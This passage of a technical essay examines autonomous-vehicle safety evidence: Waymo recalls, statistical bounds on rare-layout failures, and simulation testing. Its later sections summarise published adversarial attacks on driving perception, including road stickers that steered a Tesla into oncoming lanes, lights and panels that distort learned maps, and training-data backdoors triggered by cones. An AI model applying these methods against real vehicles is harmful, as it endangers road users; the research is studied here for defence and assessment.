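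The update may still have helped. There are no known entries for 98 days after Waymo began returning to freeways, though its return was gradual and the November filing may have started its count on 1 October. The 13 listed entries in spring fell within 38 days and the 11 in autumn within 40. These totals are hard to compare because Waymo's freeway service had expanded in between, Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and the June filing refers to "other events" that it does not list.

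Waymo also tried to fix its cars' behavior around school buses with a software update. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus but moved off before the bus's warning lights went out or its stop arm folded away. Waymo updated every affected car. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, and Reuters reported that most of the violations had happened after Waymo deployed it. The update plainly did not fix the fault completely, though the number of violations does not show whether it reduced the rate.

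For closed lanes, the useful measure would be

entry rate = closed lanes entered / closed lanes encountered

Waymo has not published how many closures its cars encountered. The rate for 11 entries would be 1.1% if there were 1,000 encounters and 0.011% if there were 100,000. If the cars encountered twice as many closures in autumn as in spring, 11 entries would mean that the rate had fallen by more than half. Waymo could calculate the rate from its driving logs, provided that it can find closures the cars failed to detect at the time.

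Waymo also has not published whether the June update included new training examples, how many there were, or whether the autumn closures resembled them. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether the model lacked examples, failed to generalise from the ones it had, or recognised the closure and chose the wrong path. Of the 24 entries, 15 happened on three days, probably because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure. The entries therefore provide less evidence than 24 independent failures would, which makes it harder to estimate how much coverage is enough.

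## How much coverage is enough

A developer that counts the layouts its cars meet, and the failures at each, can calculate an upper limit on how often the cars fail at a layout they have met many times. It can also estimate how often they will meet a layout that is missing from its data.

### Layouts the car has already met

Suppose the car fails at a share p of the reversible lanes it meets, and that each encounter is independent of the others. The chance of n encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run is very unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that p is small. By convention, the upper bound is the value of p that would have given the run only a 5% chance:

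(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 passes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A fleet that drives through 1,000 active reversible lanes a day could collect that evidence in three days.

The true rate may be far below the bound, but a clean run can't show this. A car that fails at exactly 1 lane in 1,000 would get through 3,000 such lanes without failing about one time in twenty. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 4,700 passes to support the same claim. If reviewers catch only half of the failures, the bound after a clean run doubles to 6/n.

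Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups. Driving data quickly become thin when divided this way. If only 60 of the 3,000 passes happened at night in the rain, the bound for those conditions is 3/60, or 5%.

A software update complicates the count because the 3,000 passes were made with the old version. The developer can replay the recorded encounters with the new version in a simulator, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulator is.

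### The 2016 mileage estimate

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to crashes per mile. American drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The report gives the miles an automated fleet would need to drive to match or beat those figures with 95% confidence:

| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
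|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars' death rate were only 5% lower than that of human drivers, proving it would take 215 billion miles of driving.

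Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion. They concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before release.

That conclusion was fair in 2016, but fleets have grown. With 4,488 cars, the number in Waymo's November 2026 recall, the same assumptions give about 100 days and nine years. Waymo already reports more than 200 million driverless miles, but it accumulated them after putting the cars into service and over many software versions, so they don't meet the original aim of proving safety before deployment.

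These totals are also weak evidence of how well a fleet handles unusual lanes, because it could drive 275 million miles without a death and hardly ever meet a contraflow lane. Testing one known layout takes much less driving, since n in the 3/n rule is then the number of encounters with that layout, and the miles between them don't count.

### Layouts missing from the data

A clean record at reversible lanes is no evidence about a layout that no car in the fleet has met. For that, the relevant quantity is the missing mass, the probability that the next clip shows a kind of situation that appears nowhere in the data so far. If kind k makes up a share pₖ of all driving, then

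missing mass = Σ pₖ, added up over the kinds not yet seen

The developer doesn't know these shares, but can estimate their total. Take one clip out of the collection and check whether the remaining clips contain its kind. They lack it only if that kind occurred exactly once. Doing this for every clip gives the Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

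If a million clips contain 400 kinds of road layout that each occur exactly once, the estimated chance that a new clip shows a kind missing from the data is 400 / 1,000,000, or 0.04%. A fleet that drives the equivalent of 10 million clips a day would then encounter about 4,000 such clips a day.

Most of those clips may cause no trouble, because a model can often handle a scene unlike any it has trained on. If it fails on 10% of them, the fleet has 400 such failures a day. If the fleet also encounters reversible lanes 1,000 times a day and fails at 1 in 1,000, that adds one failure a day. These numbers are invented but not unreasonable, and if they held, collecting more clips of reversible lanes would be a poor use of the next month's work.

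*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no formula can estimate the missing mass accurately, relative to its size, for every possible distribution of kinds. It constructs pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples although one has 1.4 times the missing mass of the other. This problem arises when successive kinds become rarer very quickly, for example when each is half as common as the one before. Good-Turing works well when there are a great many rare kinds, as seems likely on roads. For that case, *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) derives tight confidence intervals for the estimate. An error by a factor of 1.4 would matter much less than the practical problems described below.

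### Why a heavy tail slows progress

How fast the missing mass falls depends on how the rare kinds are distributed. Suppose the k-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/k², so the tenth is a hundredth as common as the first. After n clips, the data will contain most kinds that are more frequent than about 1 in n, which means those up to roughly k = √n. The kinds beyond that point have frequencies that add up to roughly 1/√n. A more careful sum gives

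missing mass ≈ 0.69 / √n

A tenfold cut in missing mass therefore takes a hundredfold increase in data. For the fleet driving 10 million clips a day:

| Clips collected | Missing mass | Clips a day of unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.069% | 6,900 |
| 100 million | 0.0069% | 690 |
| 10 billion | 0.00069% | 69 |

The amount of data needed depends on how steeply a layout's frequency falls with its rank k, where k = 1 is the most common layout. If frequency falls as 1/k⁴, a tenfold cut in the chance of meeting a layout absent from the training data takes about 22 times as much data. If it falls as 1/k^1.25, the same cut takes 100,000 times as much. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that a power law fits the rare end of driving behaviour, for both people and automated cars. Road layouts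 might follow one too, but this finding concerns how vehicles move, so it doesn't give the exponent for layouts.

A developer could measure how quickly frequency falls from common road layouts to rare ones by counting how many distinct kinds appear as the collection grows. If the frequency of the kth most common kind is proportional to 1/k², doubling the data adds about 41% more kinds. If it is proportional to 1/k^1.25, doubling the data adds about 74%.

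Precision also improves slowly. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) shows that under the 1/k² rule the relative error of the Good-Turing estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), and that no other method can beat that rate across all tails of this type. An estimate ten times as precise would take 10,000 times as much data. With 400 kinds seen once, however, the typical error from chance is already only about 6%, so the slow improvement is less of a concern.

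The square-root rule applies to clips collected at random. Triggers and searches can find rare layouts much faster, which is the main reason to use them. But the clips they collect would distort the Good-Turing count, so the developer needs a separate random sample to measure what is still missing.

### Koopman's two worlds

Phil Koopman, who criticised Waymo's quick fixes, made a more pessimistic argument years earlier. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and asks what a billion miles of testing would achieve.

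If there are 100 kinds of surprise and each occurs once every 100 million miles on average, a billion miles of testing reveals each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are instead 100,000 kinds and each occurs once every 100 billion miles, the same amount of testing reveals only about 1% of them. Fixing all of those would raise the average distance between surprises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

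Engineers can use the Good-Turing count to tell which world they are in, but not the surprise rate before any fixes, which is the same in both. Of about 1,000 surprises in testing, almost none would be the only one of its kind in the first world, compared with about 990 in the second. Engineers who log failures could check this long before the billionth mile.

Koopman's second world is also an extreme case, because all its surprises are equally rare. If surprises followed the 1/k² rule, the kinds still unseen after 1,000 surprises would account for only about 2% of future ones. Perfectly fixing every kind already seen would then increase the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to about 46 million. The dispute about whether coverage can work is therefore largely about the shape of the tail, which developers could measure and publish.

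Koopman's conclusion in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) is more cautious than his example. He writes that a heavy tail "could make it impossible" to reach acceptable safety by driving until something fails and then fixing it, and that a car also needs a way to detect surprises. In the more recent *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he accepts that nobody has to catch every edge case, only enough for people to accept the remaining risk. He expects that to take at least another decade, if it is possible at all. This is an experienced engineer's judgement and isn't derived from a measurement of the tail.

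He also doubts that retraining always fixes a known edge case. Both of his calculations and the 46-fold improvement above assume that it does.

### The curse of rarity

Even when rare clips are in the training data, a network may learn from them slowly. Liu and Feng (2022), in *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles*, attribute this to noise. Each training step uses a batch of clips to estimate which way to change the weights. If ordinary clips push the weights in random directions that cancel out on average, and only the rare clips push them towards safer driving, then the ordinary clips add noise to the estimate without adding information.

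Let ρ be the share of clips that are rare. If the pushes from rare and ordinary clips are about equally strong, then

variance using all clips ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using only the rare ones

When ρ is one in a million, training without separating out the rare clips takes about a million times as many clips to get an equally precise estimate. Driving also has the better-known curse of dimensionality, which Liu and Feng distinguish from this problem. In the curse of dimensionality, the number of possible scenes grows very quickly with the number of things that can vary.

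The argument is strongest at the start of training, when the network is bad at everything, and Liu and Feng say their assumption fits best there. Later, the network handles ordinary clips well, so they barely change the weights, while a clip of a closed lane that it gets wrong still changes them a lot. The factor of a million is therefore better treated as a worst case than as a description of a nearly finished model.

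Their first remedy is to train only on the rare events, which resembles the weighting methods described earlier. The developer has to choose the right events. Crashes alone are too narrow, because the network must also train on near misses in which the car did the right thing. For closed lanes, that would mean including the cars that stayed out as well as those that drove in.

### Testing where failures are likely

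Developers don't have to wait for rare layouts to turn up in ordinary driving. Kalra and Paddock named accelerated testing, simulation and scenario testing as ways to supplement road miles. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) reports that the industry had largely turned to simulation for this reason, but that developers still need a way to choose which scenes to simulate.

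Random choice wastes effort. As DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains, it may spend nearly the whole budget on safe cases. The tester can instead run difficult scenes far more often than they occur, then reduce the weight of each result to compensate. Statisticians call this importance sampling:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ [1 if test i fails, otherwise 0] × (natural frequency of scene i / frequency in the test)

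Suppose glare hides half the cones at 1 in 10,000 closures, and the car fails at 20% of those closures and at no others. It then fails at 1 in 50,000 closures overall. By the RAND method, estimating that rate to within 20% requires about 96 failures, and therefore about 4.8 million randomly sampled closures.

If the tester now runs 1,000 simulated closures, half of them with glare, the car fails about 100 times. Each failure gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which is again 1 in 50,000. This method gives about the same precision with roughly a five-thousandth of the closures.

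*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses a rare-event method of this general type. It estimates how often a continuous measure, such as the shortest time to a collision, falls below a safe limit in normal traffic. This avoids the need to define "correct" driving, which is difficult because even running a red light may be right if a truck is about to hit the car from behind.

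This is a good answer to the RAND estimate for known hazards. It still needs road data to supply the 1 in 10,000 figure. If glare actually hides the cones at 1 closure in 1,000, the method's estimate is ten times too low. Liu and Feng add that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most such methods have handled only short scenes with a few other road users.

Weighting simulated tests doesn't solve the problem of unknown layouts. If nobody put half-removed lane lines into the simulator, they never appear in the test, and no weighting can correct for that. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) similarly argues that scenario catalogues can in principle replace billions of miles of driving, but that finding enough of the unknown hazards may be too expensive if their distribution has a heavy tail. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025)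 goes further and finds no basis yet for a technical comparison of how much different test methods contribute to safety.

### When the assumptions fail

The formulas for known and unknown layouts assume that observations are independent, that the world stays the same, and that people agree on what counts as a kind of layout. They also assume that nobody deliberately picks scenes that the model handles badly, as an attacker would.

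**Independence** fails most obviously. Waymo's entries into closed lanes came in clusters, and clean passes do too. Suppose 3,000 clean passes come from 100 closures, with 30 cars going through each. If cars with the same software always succeed or fail together at a given closure, the developer has 100 independent observations, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. If their outcomes are only partly linked, with a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction gives

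3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 194

effective observations, and a bound of about 1.5%.

Clustering distorts the Good-Turing count too. If 20 cars film the same unusual closure, that kind of layout appears 20 times and isn't counted as seen once, even though the cars found it at only one place. Suppose the million clips come from 50,000 places, each filmed 20 times, and 2,000 kinds occur at only one place. Counting places gives a missing mass of 2,000 / 50,000, or 4%, a hundred times the earlier estimate. Developers should count sites or events, even though this makes their data look much smaller.

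It is reasonable to assume that the mix of road layouts stays the same for a few months on the same streets, but a company that starts driving in another city samples from a different set of roads. Road agencies also change their markings and equipment. If new kinds of layout make up 0.02% of this year's driving, the missing mass (the share of driving on kinds of layout absent from the data) starts at 0.02% or more, however many clips the company kept from previous years.

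Agreed categories are the hardest to obtain, and without them a developer could get a missing mass near zero or near 100% from the same video. Xu and colleagues use 11 categories, the last of which is "Others", so under their scheme almost any new scene belongs to a kind already seen and the missing mass is practically zero. If every combination of cone spacing, light and worn paint counts as its own kind, nearly every clip is unique and the missing mass approaches 100%.

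A useful category of road scenes would be one where a model that has learned some of the scenes can handle the rest. Which scenes belong together depends on the model, so the developer has to test the grouping, for example by leaving all closures marked with barrels out of training and checking whether the model can handle them after learning only from closures marked with cones. Small differences between scenes can matter. In Koopman's example, the right response to a person with a hand on a stop sign depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground or a road worker is holding it.

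Koopman's definition makes counting harder because he treats any mistake not caused by faulty equipment as proof that the car met something underrepresented in its training data. That includes mistakes made when the car recognises a closure but gives it too little weight, even after training on thousands of clips of closures. By this definition, coverage is never sufficient while the car still makes such mistakes, so the definition can't be used to test whether coverage has stopped helping.

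### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera system works as designed but misreads a lane. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the developer must evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The risk from unknown scenarios depends on their probability and the severity of the harm, as well as their number.

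*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes a process in which the developer tests the known unsafe scenarios, then searches for unknown ones. If the risk is too high, the developer changes the system. If the risk is acceptable, the developer evaluates what remains of it before release and keeps looking for new hazards once the cars are in service.

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that the standard requires the likelihood of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour to be "sufficiently small", and suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. The standard does not set a numerical limit. Missing mass is well suited to estimating this likelihood. With a missing mass of 0.04% and a 10% failure rate on new kinds, it is 1 in 25,000 clips. The developer then has to argue that this is acceptable, and a regulator or court may disagree.

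UL 4600, an American standard for automated vehicles, also sets no mileage target. Koopman told Congress that he is its primary author (*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023). The standard requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. The developer must also monitor the vehicles in service for signs that the argument was wrong. For example, if a safety case relied on 3,000 clean passes through closed lanes and several cars then entered the same closure on one day, the developer should recalculate the bound.

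## Experiments with markings and scenes built to mislead the car

The estimates in the previous section leave out attackers. To study what an attacker could do, security researchers look for the marking, light or shadow that a particular model handles worst, then measure how badly the model fails. These experiments can show whether a model that works on ordinary roads also works on inputs chosen to make it fail, but not how often a car will meet such inputs.

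### Stickers in front of a Tesla

The best-known experiment appears in Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). The lab tried to make a Tesla Model S with software version 2018.6.1 miss a real lane line, and then detect a lane where there was none.

The researchers had hacked the car's Autopilot computer, so they could feed altered camera images to its neural network and see which lanes it detected. They needed this access only to study the network, and the markings also work on a car that hasn't been hacked.

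Hiding a lane line was hard. Heavy noise over the left line in a camera image removed the line from the network's output, but milder noise changed the output very little. On a real road, the researchers made the left line disappear from the car's display by putting patches around it. This was the smallest change they had got to work, and they thought a driver would still notice it.

The lab suspected that Tesla's training set contained many broken and partly hidden lines. If so, covering naturally worn paint in training would also have made it harder to fool the car by deliberately erasing lines. The lab did not verify this by examining Tesla's training data or comparing the network with one that had never trained on such lines.

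Creating a fake lane was much easier. Three small squares in a camera image were enough for the network to detect a lane with high confidence. The researchers then put small stickers on the road at an intersection and let the car cross using Autosteer, its lane-keeping function. The car identified the stickers as a continuation of the line on its right. By the middle of the intersection, it had misidentified the real line on its left as the right edge of its lane, and it drove into the oncoming lane.

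The lab found that the car's software had a step for filtering out false detections and checked some of the values used to build its internal map, but the stickers got past both safeguards. The researchers concluded that the car was steering by camera-based lane recognition alone, and that it could have ignored the stickers if its software had identified the lane they led into as one for opposing traffic.

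Tesla said, in a statement Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its findings, that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* quotes Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, who largely agreed. He compared the stickers to a booby trap and thought it would be extremely difficult to set a limit for this kind of tampering.

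Tesla's answer is reasonable when a driver is paying attention, but it doesn't help a driverless taxi. Even an attentive driver has little time to react, since a car at 40 km/h crosses a 30-metre intersection in under three seconds. The booby-trap comparison is also imperfect, because a hole in the road endangers everyone, while a human driver would probably pass these stickers without noticing them.

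### Searching for markings automatically

In *Too Good to Be Safe* (2021), Jing, Tang and colleagues replaced trial and error with a search program. Several of them worked at Keen Security Lab, and they used the same car model and software as the 2019 experiment, so their study extends that experiment but doesn't independently confirm it.

The attacker in this experiment is assumed to own a car of the same model as the target but not to know how its network works. A program adds a simulated marking to a camera image and records the lane the network detects. It gives a high score if the fake lane is clear and the marking is faint, then uses the scores to propose better markings. It found a marking that produced a fake lane in each of the five scenes tried, including an underground garage. The best score was 579 on one clean surface and 108 on the dirty surface, so the network was easier to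 mislead in some places than in others.

Jing and colleagues then put stickers on a real road, where the network detected a fake lane in both bright and dark conditions. At a crossroads, with Autosteer on and nobody steering, the car followed the fake lane 5.1 metres sideways into the oncoming lane and kept driving there. Its average speed was above 40 km/h. They describe one such drive and give no success rate, so the result shows that the stickers can cause this failure but not how reliably.

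They concluded that the network was too sensitive. It detected faint marks that people overlook, but making it less sensitive could cause it to miss worn paint, a trade-off that the next section examines. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, from the same year, Sato, Shen and colleagues attacked automated lane centring with crafted patches on the road surface.

All three studies are now mainly of historical interest. The two Tesla experiments used software from 2018. The newer studies below attack published research models, not the software of a car on sale, so they can't show whether a current Tesla would still follow the stickers.

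### Maps that come out too symmetric

In newer work on online map construction, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied models that combine images from six cameras into a map of road edges, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings (*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*).

They began by measuring errors without any attack. They call a road symmetric if its left and right edges have similar or mirrored shapes, as on a straight road or at a regular crossroads. At a fork or merge, one edge bends away while the other stays fairly straight, so the road is asymmetric. To sort scenes automatically, they compute the curvature of each edge:

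k = |x′y″ − y′x″| / (x′² + y′²)^(3/2)

Here x and y give the position along the edge, and single and double primes mark first and second derivatives. A straight edge has k = 0. If the curvatures of the two edges differ by more than a set amount while one edge is nearly straight, the program flags the scene as asymmetric. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, then removes false alarms such as crossroads with irregular kerbs.

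Lou and colleagues took 100 symmetric and 100 asymmetric scenes from nuScenes, ran two mapping models on them, and sorted the predicted maps in the same way:

| Model | True road | Predicted symmetric | Predicted asymmetric | No boundary predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | Symmetric | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| MapTR | Asymmetric | 31 | 69 | 0 |
| VectorMapNet | Symmetric | 89 | 7 | 4 |
| VectorMapNet | Asymmetric | 60 | 32 | 8 |

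The paper's table shows that MapTR has a modest bias toward symmetric roads. It mapped 31 asymmetric roads as symmetric (the text says 35) and 19 symmetric roads as asymmetric. With samples of 100, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in twenty. VectorMapNet made the first error 60 times and the second 7 times, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

The models can also be confident when they are wrong. Lou and colleagues estimated uncertainty by repeating each prediction with random parts of the network switched off and measuring how much the answers varied. The estimated uncertainty was 0.178 when the model wrongly predicted that an asymmetric road was symmetric, compared with 0.464 when it predicted an asymmetric road. A fleet that uploaded only frames with high estimated uncertainty would therefore tend to miss these errors.

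Lou and colleagues partly blame the training data, in which most roads are symmetric. But 2,471 of the 10,305 training frames they examined (24%) showed asymmetric roads, a share hundreds of times that of reversible lanes in the earlier examples. If models still get a third to more than half of asymmetric roads wrong, a shortage of examples is probably not the whole explanation.

Lou and colleagues give two further causes. The network predicts each road edge partly from the others, so a straight edge on one side can make it predict a straight edge on the other. It also represents each edge as a series of points that can move freely, so nothing prevents it from flattening a curve. The researchers left changes to the network's design to others, so it is unknown how much each of the three causes contributes.

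### Attacks at forks and merges

The attacks exploit this tendency by disturbing the camera's view of the edge that bends away. The model then relies more on the opposite edge and may draw a straight road. Lou and colleagues did this with either a bright light aimed at the cameras or a printed panel beside the road. Planning the light only requires querying the model repeatedly, but computing the panel's pattern requires full access to the model's weights.

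They built two versions of each attack. One straightens the road on the map, so that the turn disappears. The other makes the turn start too early, so that the planned path may cut across the real edge of the road. They edited the light or panel into 100 nuScenes frames of asymmetric roads, ran MapTR, and gave its maps to a planner. The percentages are shares of those frames:

| Condition | Straightening: planner cannot reach a goal | Early turn: planned path crosses the real road edge |
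|---|---|---|
| No attack | 27% | 10% |
| Light, best of several random positions | 34% | 22% |
| Light, full method | 44% | 27% |
| Panel, best result from random positions | 33% | 11% |
| Panel, full method | 44% | 21% |

Without any attack, the planner failed to reach a goal in 27% of frames. An attacker who knew nothing about the symmetry bias, but tried several positions for the light at random and kept the best, still produced 12 of the 17 extra percentage points of unsafe paths. Low sun might cause some of the same errors, though Lou and colleagues did not test it.

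The bias still mattered in a separate test, where the panel made each road appear to be of the opposite type. MapTR's accuracy on road boundaries, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 48.9 to 39.2 on asymmetric roads but only from 60.4 to 59.1 on symmetric ones.

The straightening attacks also affected two newer, better models, MapQR and GeMap. These models left goals unreachable in 17% and 19% of frames without an attack, and in 26% to 39% with one. For a version of GeMap that also used a laser scanner, which neither the light nor the panel disturbs, the attacks raised the rate from 15% to 26% or 27%. The scanner helped, but the model evidently still depended on its cameras.

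The attacks work less well when the attacker computes them on a different model from the one the car uses. When Lou and colleagues computed the attacks on MapTR and used them against VectorMapNet, the straightening attacks raised the share of frames with an unreachable goal from 58% to 66% with the light and 73% with the panel. The early-turn attacks, which are more likely to put a car off the road, had no effect, and the share of unsafe paths stayed at about 25%.

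In a real-world test, a car with six cameras drove past eight forks, splits and merges on closed roads in an industrial park. Without an attack, MapTR wrongly drew one of the eight as straight. It drew all eight as straight with the light and seven with the panel. The early-turn attack worked in three scenes with the light and two with the panel. In two further scenes at night, the light still made MapTR draw the road as straight, but the panel failed because the cameras could hardly pick it up.

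The most interesting result for training coverage came from a test without an attacker, in which a passing vehicle briefly hid the turn and this alone made the car map the road as straight. An ordinary edge case had caused the same error as a constructed input, so training that fixed one might also help with the other.

### What more training on these roads achieved

Lou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning MapTR, which means training a finished model further on selected data. They used the 2,471 asymmetric frames already in the training set, with no lights or panels added. The experiment is therefore close to a direct test of whether more weight on natural layouts protects against constructed inputs. Their tables give:

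| Measure on asymmetric roads | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary accuracy without an attack | 48.9 | 52.7 |
| Goal unreachable, light | 44% | 33% |
| Goal unreachable, panel | 44% | 41% |
| Path crosses road edge, light | 26% | 21% |
| Path crosses road edge, panel | 17% | 18% |

The accompanying text reports a gain of 5.2 points in boundary accuracy, but the tables show 3.8. It also reports a reduction of up to 3 points in unsafe paths, but the tables show a 5-point reduction for the light and a slight increase for the panel. The "before" figures in the last two rows also differ slightly from the 27% and 21% in the main test.

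Fine-tuning seems to have helped against the light but hardly at all against the panel. Before fine-tuning, the straightening attack with the panel lowered boundary accuracy by about 10 or 11 points, depending on which of the study's tables is used. Afterwards, the model started from a higher accuracy, but the attack still lowered it by 10.9 points, from 52.7 to 41.8. With the light, the loss shrank from about 9 points to 6.

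A likely reason is that the light mostly hides part of the road, as a truck or glare would, and a model trained on more forks can better infer the hidden part. The panel adds a pattern computed from the model's own weights, and nothing in the extra training frames resembles that pattern.

Even the gain against the light is uncertain. Lou and colleagues give no planning results for the fine-tuned model without an attack, so some of the 11-point improvement may come from turns that the old model missed even when it wasn't attacked. They also don't say whether they recomputed the attacks for the new model. If they reused the old ones, attacks designed against the new model might succeed more often. The 3-point improvement against the panel is only three frames out of 100.

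### Why one light sometimes fails

The model has some resistance to being misled even without extra training. *TwinIR* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examined cases in which a single light failed to change the map as intended. In these cases, the model often recovered the true shape of the road from another edge that was still visible.

The researchers then let the attack interfere at two places instead of one. Averaged over three mapping models, the share of frames with an unreachable goal rose from 41.67% to 53.00%, and the share with an unsafe path rose from 26.00% to 31.67%. They used near-infrared light, which cameras record but people barely notice, and reproduced both kinds of map error with a test car.

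The earlier attack success rates are closer to lower bounds on how vulnerable the models are, because someone may find a stronger attack later, whereas a long run of clean passes gives an upper bound on a failure rate, as the previous section explained. The 44% in the 2025 study came from the best attack available to the researchers at the time.

### Shadows and wet roads found by search

Lights and printed panels look out of place beside a road. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked whether changes that look like ordinary shadows or wet asphalt could also mislead a mapping model. Their method, MIRAGE, searches for such changes with an image generator trained on real driving scenes.

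It starts from the camera images of a real scene and converts them into a compact list of numbers, z. The program changes these numbers by a small amount, δ, and the generator draws the scene again while keeping to the original road layout. MapTR then builds a map from the new images. For the attack that hides boundaries, the program looks for the δ that minimises, in outline,

MapTR's confidence in the redrawn scene + λ · (mismatch with a description)

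The description is a phrase such as "a road with shadows" or "a wet road surface", and λ sets how much it counts. The program works backwards through MapTR to find which change to z will lower the confidence, so it needs full access to the model.

On 100 nuScenes scenes, MIRAGE reduced the number of road boundaries that MapTR detected from 8.14 to 3.44 per scene, a drop of 57.7%. The drop was the same whether the search ran without a description or was steered towards shadows, and it was 53.8% when steered towards wet roads. Adding noise directly to the pixels caused a drop of 72.0%, and a roadside panel like that of Lou and colleagues caused a drop of 19.2%. Simple image filters undo much of the pixel noise's effect but much less of MIRAGE's, as a later section discusses.

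MIRAGE also made MapTR detect boundaries that did not exist, adding an average of 1.88 per scene to the normal count of about 9. The pixel noise and the panel added none on average. Steering the search towards shadows raised the number slightly to 2.10, and steering it towards wet surfaces raised it to 2.15. Wang and colleagues suggest that shadows on a straight road create lines that the model misidentifies as boundaries.

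That explanation fits the LanEvil++ tests described earlier, in which shadows lowered the accuracy of lane detectors by 7.2 percentage points. The models and measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but a shadow chosen to mislead the model seems to harm its performance far more than a typical shadow does.

Two vision-language models rated about 80% and 84% of these images as realistic, compared with 97% and 99% of the original photographs and at most 8.5% of the images with panels. Wang and colleagues report no human ratings. The two models ranked the methods in the same order but agreed only slightly better than chance on individual images.

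A more serious limitation is that MIRAGE alters each camera's image separately, so a shadow in the front camera's view may not continue correctly into the side camera's, as a real shadow would. The 57.7% therefore applies to edited images, and a real shadow or puddle might well have a smaller effect.

In the only physical test, a small one, two team members chalked the main shapes of MIRAGE's patterns on a closed private road. MapTR lost the central lane divider when the pattern was meant to hide boundaries, and with the other pattern it reported a pedestrian crossing and a piece of road edge that weren't there. Wang and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. They don't report a comparison with arbitrary chalk drawings, so it is hard to tell how much the computed pattern mattered. The camera was mounted on a Tesla Model 3, but its images went to MapTR, not to Tesla's software.

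They also looked for similar errors in unaltered images. MapTR missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of 6,008 nuScenes samples, though most of these errors were small truncations that a planner can tolerate. They then picked the 150 worst samples (2.5% of the total), 50 for each of three kinds of failure. The planned path crossed a road boundary in 28% of the samples with the worst mix of missed and false elements, and in 24% of those with the most missed elements. When they used MIRAGE to hide boundaries in randomly chosen scenes, the path crossed a boundary in 52% of them, about twice the rate in those two groups of unaltered samples.

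Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that MIRAGE amplifies a weakness the model already has. If they are right, collecting the worst natural samples and training on them would address the same weakness. They list training with altered lighting and surfaces among possible defences but did not try it. The fine-tuning result above suggests that such training could help with natural failures but do little against a determined search.

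### Poisoned training data

The attacks described so far do not alter the model, but someone who can tamper with its training data can plant a weakness in advance. Lou and colleagues mention two studies of such attacks on lane detection, Han, Xu and colleagues' *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) and Zhang, Liu and colleagues' *Towards Robust Physical-World Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024). In these attacks, a common object such as a traffic cone triggers the weakness and makes the trained model badly misplace the lane.

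An attacker could add training clips that show a particular arrangement of cones, with labels that put the lane in the wrong place. The model would learn to connect that arrangement with the wrong lane. It would behave normally on every clip without those cones, so its score on a clean test set would not reveal the problem.

A simple calculation shows how this depends on coverage. Let c be the number of correctly labelled clips with that arrangement, and b the number of poisoned ones. If the network can't tell the two groups apart, its best output follows the shares of the labels, as with the identical photographs of a reversible lane. The probability it gives to the wrong lane is then

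b / (b + c)

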